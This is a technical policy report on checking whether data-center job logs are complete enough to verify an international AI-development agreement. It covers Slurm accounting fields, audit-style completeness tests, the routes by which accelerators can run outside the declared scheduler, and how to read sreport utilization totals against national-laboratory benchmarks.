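# Computing outside the declared scheduler and the completeness of job logs in AI verification

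## What a job log records and what would make it complete

A job log is the record a data center's scheduling software keeps of the work it assigns to machines. Operators use these logs to bill customers, share capacity among users and trace failures. The same records could serve as evidence under an agreement on AI. If two governments agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without testing it first, each would want to know what the other's accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs) had been used for.

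*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way for a data center to make the case that it has not violated an agreement. The data center keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets outsiders verify it, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. A job log is an obvious starting point for such a registry, but it lists only the jobs that passed through the scheduler that keeps it. Accelerators can also run without that scheduler, and the log has no entries for that work.

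The terms "Prover" and "Verifier" come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The Prover operates the hardware and declares how it was used. The Verifier checks the declaration, and inspectors act for the Verifier. The declared scheduler is the one whose logs the Prover hands over as the record of its computing.

### One training job, from submission to log entry

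Slurm, an open-source scheduler for Linux clusters, is a convenient example because its documentation is public. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes a central program on a management machine and a smaller program on every node. A node is one server, usually with several accelerators. Slurm groups nodes into partitions, each with its own rules about who may run jobs and how large and long those jobs may be. A job is an allocation of nodes or other resources to a user for a set time.

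Suppose an engineer wants to train a model on 512 accelerators in a cluster with eight per node. On Monday morning she submits a script to request 64 nodes in a partition named "train". The nodes she needs are under a reservation, meaning an administrator has set them aside for a period, in this case for maintenance. Her job waits in the queue until the reservation ends at three o'clock that afternoon. Slurm then allocates 64 nodes, and the training code runs for three days.

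The engineer's job would leave an entry like the one below. The field names come from SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that prints the log, and the values are invented.

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | Number of the job | 70412 |
| User | Who ran it | mlin |
| Partition | Group of nodes it ran in | train |
| Reservation | Reservation it ran under, if any | (none) |
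| Submit | When the user submitted it | 2 Nov, 09:00 |
| Eligible | When it became eligible to run | 2 Nov, 09:00 |
| Start | When it began | 2 Nov, 15:00 |
| End | When it terminated | 5 Nov, 15:00 |
| NodeList | Nodes it ran on | node[101-164] |
| AllocTRES | Resources allocated to it | 512 GPUs, among others |
| State | How it ended | COMPLETED |

An inspector can calculate the job's size from this entry: 512 accelerators for 72 hours, or 36,864 accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it is working. The figure would be the same if the code had hung on the first evening and left the chips idle for the rest of the job, because the entry records what Slurm allocated. On some clusters, administrators have configured a resource with the "no_consume" setting, and the log then shows zero for that resource regardless of what Slurm allocated.

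Inspectors can misread the log. By default, the command prints only the current day's jobs on the local cluster, and ordinary users see only their own. If Slurm requeued a job after a failure, the default output shows only the most recent run. If the engineer's job had lost a node after 40 hours and restarted from the queue, the printout would omit those first 40 hours, or 20,480 accelerator-hours, although the database would still hold them. An option includes such records. Inspectors could also count too much. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes several records for each job, one for the whole job and others for its steps, so adding them all together would count the same hours more than once. Inspectors therefore need the database itself, or at least the exact command that produced the extract.

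### Authentic, accurate, complete

Authenticity, accuracy and completeness are separate properties of any log that a Prover hands over. The log is authentic if the scheduler wrote its records and no one has altered them, accurate if the information in it about its jobs is true, and complete if it includes every use of the accelerators.

Cryptography and physical security are good at protecting a record once it exists. A digital signature lets the Verifier confirm that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. A log server that is tamper-proof, or that shows traces of interference, makes it hard to rewrite old entries. But these protections can't ensure that a record is true, or that Slurm wrote one at all. The engineer chose her own job name, and if she had typed "weather-model", Slurm would have stored that name, and the operator could have signed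 the record and stored it securely.

Even jobs that pass through Slurm can leave no record. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that Slurm's central program sends each record to a separate database program for storage. If administrators never configure accounting storage, Slurm stores nothing. Sites that don't much care about utilization can use a setting called "nojobs" to keep job information out of the database while still enforcing usage limits. If the database program is down long enough for the queue of waiting records to fill, Slurm starts dropping messages. Administrators can also have the database purge jobs past a certain age, with or without archiving them first. All of these have ordinary uses or causes, and any records that remain can still be authentic and accurate.

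Job numbers provide a partial check on completeness. Slurm ordinarily numbers jobs in sequence, so a gap may point to a missing record. A gap may also have a harmless cause, such as a job that a user submitted on hold and never released, which doesn't appear in the default printout. More importantly, work that nobody submitted to Slurm leaves no gap, because it never received a number.

Baker and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a more ambitious kind of record. They consider accelerators that sign cryptographic certificates of their own work, and they want those certificates to be comprehensive as well as authentic, since a Prover might delete a certificate or never make one. They list several remedies, which a Verifier could combine:

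- Each chip keeps a secure count of the certificates it has made, or securely stores the certificates themselves.
- Chips stay powered and hold the certificates in memory, with some proof that the power never went off.
- Each certificate carries the amount of computing behind it, and the Verifier compares the sum with a total established separately.
- Chips lose some of their functions unless they receive regular confirmation that their certificates have arrived.

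Three of these depend on trusted software or hardware inside the accelerators, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand attack by a determined state. Their version of the comparison of totals also relies on trusted software, but the same method applies to an ordinary job log, where one total comes from the scheduler's records and the other from a separate measurement.

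### The direction of a test

Financial auditors have long dealt with missing records. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, the American board that oversees audits of public companies, states that an auditor who samples recorded items can't detect an understatement caused by omitted ones. The sample has to come from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents, and for unrecorded purchases by starting from later cash payments.

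The same standard warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material error if the procedure is wrong for the purpose. For example, confirming recorded receivables (money that customers owe) cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. Likewise, an inspector who verified every entry in a job log, even by re-running the code, could still miss jobs that were never logged.

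The accountancy body ACCA teaches its students that the direction of an audit test depends on what is being tested. Auditors trace ledger entries back to invoices and orders to test whether recorded sales occurred, and trace orders forward into the ledger to test whether the record is complete. For physical goods, they do both. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, which applied to accounting periods from late 2010 to mid-2016, an auditor attending a stock count could trace items from the count records to the shelves and from the shelves to the records.

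Accelerators are physical goods, so an inspector can check a job log much as an auditor checks a warehouse's inventory. The inspector can test the log's accuracy by picking an entry, such as job 70412, and looking for evidence that nodes 101 to 164 were at work between Monday and Thursday. To find a job missing from the log, the inspector has to start from the machines, by picking a rack and an hour last month, establishing that the machines were drawing heavy power, and looking for a logged job that accounts for it.

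A completeness test must therefore start from evidence, independent of the log, of which machines the log should cover. A list of nodes exported from Slurm is not enough, because a server never added to Slurm is missing from both the list and the log. Purchase records or the operator's asset register are better, though the Prover wrote or holds those too. A count by the inspectors, or readings from meters they control, is better still.

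### Where completeness fits in verification

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals. Subgoal 1.A is to verify that declared uses happened as the Prover declared them, and 1.B is to verify that those uses comply with the rules. Subgoal 2.A is to verify that declared clusters had no large undeclared uses, and 2.B is to verify that no large undeclared clusters exist.

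The completeness of job logs belongs to 2.A, but 2.B can arise in the same data center, because Baker and colleagues include under 2.B clusters hidden as parts of known data centers. A declared node that runs work outside the declared scheduler falls under 2.A, while an identical node nearby that the Prover never declared as hardware falls under 2.B. An inspector can't tell the two apart without the hardware declaration, and may not know which problem a node presents until the hardware count is finished.

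A Prover with something to hide needs to defeat only one subgoal and would presumably choose the weakest, so careful work on 1.A helps little if 2.A is weak. Baker and colleagues also warn that small violations under different subgoals could add up to a large one. They suggest a buffer, for instance setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall threshold.

Their definition of "large-scale" also determines how complete a log has to be. They mean the amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. At the low end, 2,000 accelerators running for 60 days provide 2.88 million accelerator-hours, or about 78 jobs the size of the engineer's. A Verifier using that threshold can ignore a forgotten test run. But the share of a site's computing that can go unlogged shrinks as the site grows. Over those 60 days, 2.88 million accelerator-hours is 20 percent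 of the total for a data center with 10,000 accelerators and 2 percent for one with 100,000.

### The accounting identity

Compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues use the term, compares the sources of computing with its declared uses and asks whether the uses explain nearly all of it. Measured in accelerator-hours over a fixed period, the comparison takes this form:

**installed accelerators × hours in the period = logged job hours + documented time without jobs + remainder**

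Documented time without jobs is time when nodes were idle, broken or under maintenance, which Slurm sorts into its own categories. The remainder is the time still unexplained. The equation is true by definition, so its usefulness depends entirely on where each number comes from.

In a hypothetical data center, inspectors walk the halls and count 1,250 nodes with eight accelerators each, but the operator's scheduler lists only 1,200 nodes. The table shows the figures for a 30-day month (720 hours) calculated from each count.

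| | Inspectors' count | Scheduler's count |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 | 9,600 |
| Accelerator-hours in the month | 7,200,000 | 6,912,000 |
| Logged job hours | 5,900,000 | 5,900,000 |
| Documented time without jobs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Remainder | 300,000 | 12,000 |

Using the inspectors' count of installed hardware, 300,000 accelerator-hours need an explanation, equivalent to 417 accelerators running all month. Using the scheduler's count, almost all the hours are accounted for, because that count leaves out 50 nodes that were also never in the log. Those nodes may be boxed spares or may have been training a model. The difference between the two results illustrates the auditors' point about direction.

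Slurm's partitions can overlap, so adding up capacity partition by partition would count a node twice if it belongs to two of them. Jobs that run across the start or end of the month have to be cut at the boundary. Logged hours measure how long jobs held the accelerators, and whether the declared work needed that many hours is a separate calculation.

A remainder also differs from unexplained hours, which are active accelerator-hours that match neither a logged job nor another documented use. Some of the 300,000 hours may be idle time that nobody recorded, which is a harmless gap in the records. It is worse if an operator runs an unlogged job on nodes recorded as idle. The table counts those hours as documented time without jobs, so the remainder can be zero while the accelerators run at full capacity. To catch this, inspectors have to measure whether the chips were working.

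## How accelerators come to run without a job record

An accelerator can run work for any program that has permission to use it. Slurm starts the processes of the jobs it schedules, but neither the chip nor its driver (the software through which programs access the chip) checks whether Slurm started a process.

Most work that bypasses Slurm does so for ordinary business reasons. Data centers run customer-facing services under a second scheduler, rent out whole servers, test new hardware and keep spares. These activities usually leave records elsewhere, for example in another scheduler's database, a billing system or a repair ticket. Inspectors need to know which of these activities a site carries out and get the records for each before treating a gap in the job log as suspicious.

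### Second schedulers

Many data centers that use Slurm also use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across many machines in containers (packages that hold a program and the files it needs). Its basic unit is the Pod, one or more containers that run together on a node. SchedMD's *Slurm Bridge* says a site might want both because Kubernetes is good at work that runs indefinitely and grows with demand, while Slurm is good at work that runs for a limited time across many nodes with well-defined needs. By this description, training a model suits Slurm, and serving it to users suits Kubernetes. Crusoe, a cloud company that sells a managed version of Slurm on top of Kubernetes, divides the work in much the same way.

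Work run outside the declared scheduler can use many accelerator-hours. In the hypothetical data center of the accounting example, inspectors counted 50 more nodes than Slurm listed, and 300,000 accelerator-hours were unexplained. If 40 of the extra nodes had served a chatbot under Kubernetes all month, they would account for 230,400 of those hours. Slurm's log would be authentic and accurate but would contain none of this work.

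The records an inspector needs depend on how the two systems are combined. In the simplest arrangement, each system has its own machines, so inspectors need both node lists and have to check that every machine appears on at least one.

A site can also run Slurm inside Kubernetes, using software called the Slurm operator. NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* describes such clusters with more than 1,000 nodes and 8,000 GPUs, which train and serve language models every day. Each Slurm node is a Pod that runs Slurm's node software. According to slides from SchedMD (2025), now part of NVIDIA, Kubernetes does not schedule or manage the jobs. Its records show only a worker Pod, which may stay up for weeks, and the jobs inside it appear only in Slurm's database. Adding the hours from both systems would count the same accelerators twice, while reading only Slurm's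 log would miss every Pod that isn't a Slurm worker. The number of workers can also rise and fall with demand, so accelerators that Slurm releases overnight may go to other Pods until morning.

Inspectors should also find out where the accounting database is hosted. AWS's *Running Slurm on Amazon EKS with Slinky* describes a setup in which the database runs by default in the same Kubernetes deployment as the rest of Slurm, so whoever administers that deployment presumably also controls the job records. The database can be hosted elsewhere, which a Verifier would probably prefer.

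Slurm Bridge works in the other direction by letting Slurm schedule Kubernetes workloads. The bridge creates a Slurm job to represent the workload, Slurm allocates the nodes, and Kubernetes software on those nodes runs the Pods. This makes Slurm's log more complete, because some Kubernetes work now appears in it. But SchedMD describes the bridge as managing "select" workloads. The others get no Slurm job, so an inspector who sees Kubernetes work in the log can't conclude that all of it is there.

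Large companies may have more than two schedulers. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's private cloud, which had tens of regions, millions of machines and tens of thousands of GPUs. Engineers submit training work to a scheduler, also called MAST. Databases, stream processing and data analysis each have their own scheduler. A separate system assigns machines to pools and revises the assignments periodically, for example every 30 minutes, so the set of machines under one scheduler can change during the day. A complete log from MAST would cover training, but inspectors would still have to ask which system assigns machines to serve finished models.

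Meta's schedulers share one cluster manager, a lower layer of software that starts containers and monitors their health. At a site like this, inspectors would do better to start with the cluster manager's records, because work from all the schedulers passes through it. Elsewhere, they need a list of every system that can place work on accelerators. Many systems could be on that list, including Run:ai, a platform for allocating GPUs to AI workloads that NVIDIA released as open-source software in October 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

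Kubernetes can also run Pods that its scheduler never placed. Each node has an agent, the kubelet, which normally starts containers on instructions from central control software. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026) describes Pods that the kubelet manages directly. Their main use is to run the control software, since the scheduler can't place any Pods until it is running.

For each static Pod, the kubelet tries to create a "mirror Pod", an entry in the central records whose name ends with the name of the node. Deleting the entry doesn't stop the static Pod, and the kubelet creates the entry again. Inspectors can list the mirror Pods to see whether any are on nodes with accelerators. The documentation recommends a different mechanism for running the same program on every node, so a static Pod that kept accelerators busy would be unusual enough to ask about. The absence of a mirror Pod is weaker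 evidence, because the kubelet can fail to create one. Inspectors can check more reliably by looking on the node for the files from which the kubelet starts static Pods.

Another weakness of Kubernetes as a source for accounting is that its central records describe the present state of the cluster, and a Pod's entry disappears once someone deletes the Pod. Inspectors reviewing last month's work therefore depend on whatever history the site chose to archive.

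Newer tools record some of this. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) presents a component, built on an open-source project from Google, that watches Kubernetes and writes an inventory entry for each AI workload it recognizes. It addresses a problem close to an inspector's, since application teams change their workloads independently of the platform and the platform's deployment files therefore can't establish what is running on each node. The tool covers only certain kinds of workload, only when they carry a recognized sign of AI, and only in the parts of the cluster where an administrator has turned it on. Its inventory is therefore decent evidence that a listed workload ran, but very little evidence that nothing else did.

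### Bare metal and reserved capacity

A customer who rents bare metal gets a whole physical server, with no provider software between the customer and the hardware. Customers may want full control of the machine or to keep their code and data away from the provider. Many install their own scheduler. The provider's records then show that a customer had, say, 100 nodes in November, but only the customer holds any record of the jobs.

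*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information that cloud providers can hold about their customers' work. The first two columns below follow that account, and the third applies it to bare metal.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | On a bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| Billing: hardware rented and hours of use | Yes | Still available |
| Power use and network traffic between nodes | Yes | Still available, from the provider's own meters and switches |
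| How busy the accelerators and their memory are | Some do | Usually available only if the customer shares it |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Not available |

The third row changes most on bare metal, because providers take such measurements through privileged software on the node, which they don't have there. Heim and colleagues point out that power and traffic data are useful even without these measurements. A node draws considerably more power when working than when idle, although power does not rise in proportion to computing. Traffic can reveal which nodes are working together. In six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues learned that providers often already collect data about clusters and nodes to improve their services. Inspectors may therefore be able to get these data for past months too.

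The rental record sets an upper limit on how much computing the customer did. A customer that rented 100 eight-accelerator nodes for 30 days had 576,000 accelerator-hours available. It could have used them for one training run, for hundreds of experiments or for serving a model, or it could have left the machines idle. To find out which, inspectors need the customer's own job log and some evidence from outside that log.

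Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find billing data very hard or impossible to falsify, but they are considering a customer who tries to deceive its provider. Under an international agreement, the same government might direct both the customer and the provider, and the billing data would then not be independent of the Prover. Power and traffic readings are more useful in this case, if the inspectors control the meters or can test them.

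Reservations inside a company raise a milder version of the problem. A research group with reserved nodes usually submits jobs through Slurm, and the log entries name the reservation. Some groups instead take over the nodes for a few weeks and run their work outside Slurm. SchedMD's *sreport* describes usage reports that count most active reservations as allocated time whether or not a job ran, so the hours can look used in both cases. Inspectors can compare the length of the reservation with the jobs logged under it and ask the group about the unaccounted hours.

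### Maintenance, burn-in and benchmark runs

Some hardware fails early in its life, so operators run new machines at full load for hours or days before users depend on them. This is called burn-in. Operators also run benchmarks after repairs and software updates to see whether performance has dropped.

Light tests often aren't enough to show that a cluster works properly. In September 2026, NVIDIA warned that healthy readings from every GPU and network link don't guarantee that a cluster can handle real AI work. In November it added that one underperforming GPU can slow an entire training job, even though its node may pass basic checks and show normal utilization. Useful tests therefore tend to resemble real training. For example, when NVIDIA compared Slurm inside Kubernetes with ordinary Slurm, it measured how fast GPUs could exchange and combine data, which they do constantly in large training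 runs.

A demanding burn-in test and a forbidden training run can look alike from outside, because both draw a lot of power and send heavy traffic among hundreds of chips. Inspectors can tell them apart more reliably by duration and paperwork. Burn-in should follow a delivery or a repair and leave work orders, test results by serial number and records of faulty parts returned to the supplier.

Staff can submit some of these tests through Slurm, often in a partition that only they can use, and the job log then has ordinary entries for them. Tests on a machine that hasn't yet joined Slurm leave no entries, and neither do programs that staff start by hand on a node they have taken out of service. Slurm's reports count time in a maintenance reservation as planned downtime, which doesn't show what the accelerators were doing.

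Testing can use a lot of computing. A three-day burn-in of 10,000 new accelerators takes 720,000 accelerator-hours, a quarter of the 2.88 million at the low end of "large-scale". A twelve-day burn-in would reach that figure. An operator might have a good reason to test for twelve days, such as a faulty batch of network cables, but a test of that size should produce a large file of results, which inspectors should ask to see.

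### Direct logins and leftover processes

An engineer whose training job has slowed down may log in to one of its nodes and run a small test on the accelerators by hand. Administrators do the same when they look for faults. Sites can restrict such logins, for example with Slurm's pam_slurm_adopt module, which turns away users who have no job on the node and attaches other users' login sessions to their jobs. Administrators can usually still get in, because they need to fix nodes when Slurm itself is broken.

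A process can also keep running after its job ends. Slurm normally stops a job's processes at that point, but it can miss one that it wasn't tracking. Job 70412, the engineer's job from the earlier example, ended at 3 p.m. on a Thursday. If a leftover process had kept eight accelerators busy until 9 a.m. on Monday, it would have used 720 accelerator-hours that aren't in the log. If Slurm had meanwhile given the node to another user, someone reading the log would attribute all the activity there to the new job.

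The node's operating system normally records logins, and it can also record processes if administrators enable this. Monitoring data is often more convenient. In NVIDIA's setup for Slurm on Kubernetes, software collects measurements from each GPU and labels them with the Slurm job number, which it gets from scripts that run when a job starts and ends. Unlabeled activity is worth checking because it may have run outside Slurm, although a failed script could also leave activity unlabeled.

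Operators increasingly collect this sort of data for their own purposes. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) describes a platform that combines signals from GPUs, networks, storage, schedulers and workloads so that staff can trace a slow job to the faulty part. A site with such a system may already hold much of what an inspector would ask for, but the data comes from the Prover, so inspectors would have to test it before relying on it.

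Honest uses of this route should be small, typically a few nodes for a few hours or a weekend. To run a program on 64 nodes at once, someone would have to start it on all of them, leaving logins or remote commands on each node, and the program would create traffic among them. An operator could hardly explain that activity as debugging.

### Nodes outside the scheduler

Racks can spend weeks in a data center before any scheduler has a record of them. At Meta, staff set up new racks after delivery and bring them online as demand requires, and the company's platforms start to meter usage only after that. Meta orders the racks under a plan its leaders have approved, so written records exist well before metering starts. Inspectors can compare each rack's delivery date with the date it first appears in Slurm and ask how it was used in between.

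Some machines miss registration by accident. Under the Slurm operator, nodes register themselves when they start. Administrators don't have to list them in Slurm's configuration file first, so that file is an unreliable list of the cluster's machines. Version 1.1.0 of the operator added a repair for healthy workers that haven't registered with Slurm, which suggests that working machines had sometimes been left out unintentionally.

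Administrators also remove nodes from the configuration to repair them, retire them or move them to another cluster. Each removal should leave a change record with a date and a reason. If a node was removed from Slurm in March for repair and was still drawing full power in May, the repair ticket is not a sufficient explanation.

Spares are harder to judge because they are meant to be ready and unused. Choudhury and colleagues report that Meta's pools include enough extra machines to cover both scattered failures and large ones, such as a power outage that takes tens of thousands of machines offline. Those pools are visible to the schedulers, while other operators may keep spare nodes powered and cabled but outside the scheduler until they need them.

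The risk depends on the size of the site. At a data center with 10,000 accelerators, a 3 percent stock of spares would be 300 accelerators, which could supply 432,000 accelerator-hours over 60 days, or 15 percent of the 2.88 million threshold. At a site ten times larger, the same percentage would supply 4.32 million accelerator-hours, so the spares alone could support a large-scale violation. Inspectors can find these spares only by counting the hardware independently of the scheduler.

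### Cryptocurrency mining on research computers

Sometimes the operator doesn't know about the extra work either. Mining cryptocurrency takes a great deal of computing, and large research computers attract people who want to do it at someone else's expense.

*Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) reports that two men were charged with breaking into the networks of at least four American universities between mid-2016 and late 2019. Prosecutors allege that the men searched for institutions with vulnerable supercomputers, stole credentials and installed mining software. The indictment accuses them of making at least one supercomputer mine cryptocurrency for them, which took much of its processing power away from its owner. *Canadian Extradited to US Over Cryptomining Hacks on University Supercomputers* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the currency as Electroneum.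 These are allegations, and in November 2026 one of the men had only just appeared in an American court and prosecutors were still seeking the other's extradition.

More recently, in late May 2026, intruders put mining software on parts of Lengau, a South African national research supercomputer with more than 32,000 processor cores. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the science minister, Blade Nzimande, blamed vulnerabilities in an aging system with some parts that their makers no longer fully support.

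Neither article explains how anyone discovered the mining, which is what an inspector would most want to know. The scale of the mining is also uncertain. The dates in the American case cover the alleged break-ins, and the mining on any one machine may have been much briefer. Mzekandaba does not say how many of Lengau's nodes were affected or how long the software ran, and the 32,000 cores belong to ordinary processors rather than accelerators.

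It is also unclear whether either group of intruders bypassed a scheduler. Someone with a stolen password can submit a job like any other user, and the log would then record the job under the account holder's name, making the log inaccurate but still complete.

Even so, the cases suggest that a Prover may be unable to explain unlogged activity because the Prover is a victim, so an inspector who finds such activity shouldn't assume that the operator arranged it. The South African response included tighter access controls and better monitoring for abnormal workloads. Because this monitoring starts from the machines, it can find work with no job record.

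### Records and checks for each route

The table below lists where inspectors can look. Nearly all the records in the third column belong to the Prover. Inspectors can use them to explain unlogged work they have already found, but not to establish that they have found all of it.

| Route | Honest use | Record left | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scheduler | Serving models, running databases, analyzing data | The other scheduler's database, cluster manager records, archived Kubernetes history | List every system that can place work on accelerators, then compare their node lists with the hardware count |
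| Static Pods | Starting Kubernetes' own control software | A mirror Pod, and a file on the node | Look for mirror Pods on nodes with accelerators, and examine the files on those nodes |
| Bare metal and reserved capacity | Giving a customer or team full control of its machines | Contracts, invoices, reservations, power and traffic data | Compare the rented or reserved hours with the user's own job log, and test both against power and traffic |
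| Maintenance, burn-in and benchmarks | Finding faulty or slow hardware | Work orders, test results, supplier returns | Compare the length and size of tests with deliveries, repairs and the results on file |
| Direct logins and leftover processes | Debugging, or an accident | Login and process records, GPU measurements with no job label | Look for active accelerators on nodes with no job, or after a job has ended |
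| Unregistered, removed and spare nodes | Installation, repair, replacement of failed machines | Purchase orders, delivery notes, change records | Count the hardware independently, and measure whether nodes outside the scheduler are active |
| Intruders | None | Malware, suspicious logins, lost capacity | Monitor the machines for work that neither users nor staff can explain |

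## Reading the scheduler's totals for idle, down and maintenance time

Besides the job log, Slurm keeps totals of how its nodes spent their time. Administrators print them with the sreport command, and its cluster utilization report can summarize a whole month in one line. An operator filling in the accounting identity would likely take the documented time without jobs from this line. Inspectors can use it to see quickly how a site's hours were spent, provided they know what Slurm counts under each heading.

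### What each column includes

The Reported column gives all the time for which Slurm has records, and five other columns divide that total. The definitions below follow SchedMD's current manual, and the right-hand column adds what an accelerator could be doing during that time. Draining a node means stopping Slurm from starting new jobs there, usually so that someone can repair it.

| Column | Time it covers | What an accelerator could be doing |
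|---|---|---|
| Allocated | Jobs, or most kinds of active reservation, held the nodes | Training at full speed, waiting for data, or nothing |
| Down | Nodes had failed, or administrators had fully drained them | Sitting broken, running a repair test, or running a program that someone started by hand |
| Planned Down | Nodes were in a maintenance reservation, or in Slurm's "powered down" or "future" states | Nothing, a burn-in test, or work for another scheduler |
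| Planned | Nodes stood empty while jobs in the queue couldn't start because of their size or length | Usually nothing, though work outside Slurm is possible |
| Idle | All remaining time | The same |

The right-hand column allows so much because Slurm compiles this report without measuring the chips. Some sites have Slurm collect GPU utilization while jobs run, but those measurements don't enter these totals. If an inspector requests GPU utilization in this report, it shows zero even where the job records contain a real figure.

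Suppose the engineer who wants 64 nodes submits her job when only 50 are free. Slurm may keep those 50 empty until 14 more come free, and it records the time they spend waiting in the Planned column. According to SchedMD, a site that doesn't need to separate Planned time from Idle time can add the two together.

Older versions of Slurm called this column "Reserved", which confused even experienced users. In *Determining Cluster Usage Rate* (Young, 2021), a discussion on the Slurm users' mailing list, one administrator called the documentation "somewhat nebulous" and noted that the job log used the same word for the time a job spent waiting. Another administrator was running a version from 2018. Inspectors should therefore ask which version produced a printout and use that version's manual to read it.

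### Exceptions that change the totals

By default, the report counts processor cores rather than accelerators, and the share of time allocated can differ between the two. In Young's thread, one cluster had 98.22 percent of its processor time allocated but only 86.52 percent of its memory. The gap for GPUs could be as large or larger, for example if users run ordinary programs on GPU nodes without using the GPUs. Inspectors need to request the GPU line and check that the site tracks GPUs. Neither of the two clusters whose settings appear in the thread listed GPUs as a tracked resource.

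Maintenance can appear under different headings depending on how an administrator sets up the reservation. If the reservation has only the MAINT flag, Slurm counts the time as Planned Down. If the administrator also adds IGNORE_JOBS, Slurm leaves the reservation out of this report and counts any jobs inside it as usual. The rest of the time would presumably fall under Idle. A two-day upgrade of 100 eight-accelerator nodes takes 38,400 accelerator-hours, so two honest sites doing the same upgrade could differ by that much in both Planned Down and Idle.

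Inspectors can resolve this with a separate sreport command that lists reservations with their flags, start times and end times. But that command gives a reservation's full length even when only part of it falls within the requested period, so inspectors have to subtract any time outside that period before comparing the reservation with the monthly totals.

Nodes that Slurm lists as "future" or "powered down" may also be in use. A "future" node is one that administrators have entered in Slurm's configuration for later. It may still be in a crate, or it may already be installed, cabled and running someone else's work. "Powered down" is only Slurm's record of the node's state, and inspectors would need a power reading to confirm it.

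The total, Reported, can itself shrink, because a node counts only for the time it was in the cluster that month. If an administrator removed 40 of the 1,200 nodes that Slurm listed in the hypothetical data center after the first ten days of a 30-day month, Reported would fall by 153,600 accelerator-hours. The columns could still add up to the total, because the missing time would be absent from both. To detect the change, an inspector can divide Reported by the 720 hours in the month, which gives an average of about 9,387 accelerators instead of 9,600, and then ask what happened to the others.

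Drained hardware can cause the opposite problem. Suppose an administrator drains one faulty GPU in a node, but a job holds that GPU for another 20 hours. Slurm counts those 20 accelerator-hours as both Allocated and Down. If Allocated and Down together exceed the cluster's capacity, Slurm reduces Down to fit and writes a warning to its database program's log. Draining a whole node doesn't cause this overlap, because Slurm doesn't count the node as Down until its last job has left.

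Allocated time can also be too high at sites that let several jobs share the same resources. This produces a similar warning in the database program's log, so inspectors should request that log along with the report.

The figures come from Slurm's hourly, daily and monthly summaries, so the shortest period an inspector can request is an hour. This hardly matters for a monthly total. The lack of node names in the summaries matters more, because an inspector who wants to know which machines were down on a particular day needs Slurm's separate records of when nodes changed state.

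### Adding up the manual's example

SchedMD's manual includes a sample report for one hour on a small cluster in August 2024. The figures are in CPU-minutes (one processor for one minute).

| Column | CPU-minutes |
|---|---|
| Allocated | 770 |
| Down | 120 |
| Planned Down | 239 |
| Idle | 3,791 |
| Planned | 239 |
| **Sum of the five columns** | **5,159** |
| **Reported** | **4,920** |

The five columns add up to 239 more than the reported total, and 239 is the figure under both Planned Down and Planned. With either one removed, the report balances. The manual doesn't explain the discrepancy. It probably repeats one quantity by mistake, though this is only a guess. The discrepancy doesn't look like the double count from drained hardware, which would affect Allocated and Down. The printout also shortens "PlannedDown" to "Planned", so a reader could easily confuse the two columns with that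 heading.

In Young's thread, the columns for processors and memory add up to 100.00 percent at both clusters, so real reports can balance. The excess in the manual's example is nearly 5 percent of the total. At a site with 9,600 accelerators, an error of that size would come to about 336,000 accelerator-hours in a month, more than the 300,000 hours that needed explaining in the earlier example. Inspectors should therefore add up the columns before using any of them.

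An inspector could also divide the example's 4,920 CPU-minutes by 60, which gives 82 processors, and compare that number with a list of the hardware. The inspector could then compare Allocated with the total for the jobs. The manual's report on job sizes for the same hour also gives 770, and its list of top users adds up to 769, presumably because of rounding. If Allocated had been well above the job total, one possible reason would have been reservations with no jobs running in them.

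### How much time real clusters spend without jobs

To judge a declaration, inspectors need to know what honest operators report. Some of the best figures come from American national laboratories, which publish yearly assessments of their supercomputers. OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge, ran Frontier and Summit in 2024. ALCF, its counterpart at Argonne, ran Polaris, which has 2,240 GPUs.

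Both facilities publish the share of time a machine was available to users, calculated with and without scheduled outages, and the share of available node-hours spent running users' jobs. The table converts those figures into time lost. The two outage columns are shares of the whole period, and the last column is a share of available time.

| Machine and year | Scheduled outages | Unscheduled outages | Available but unused |
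|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2024 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 13.3% |
| Summit, 2024 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 26.7% |
| Polaris, 2023 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| Polaris, 2024 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 5.3% |

Outages took up 1.5 to 6.2 percent of the time. Operators expect more trouble with new machines, and OLCF's target for overall availability is 80 percent in the first year, 85 percent in the second and 90 percent after that. But Frontier did much better than its target in 2024, so a Prover shouldn't be able to justify 15 percent downtime merely by citing a target.

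Large outages should also leave written records. ALCF's assessment gives a date and cause for each significant outage, such as a management software upgrade in late April 2024 and a storage replacement in September. Both facilities count an outage as scheduled only if users had at least 24 hours' notice for an emergency fix, or 72 hours for regular maintenance. Those notices are useful to inspectors because staff write them before the outage and send them to many people.

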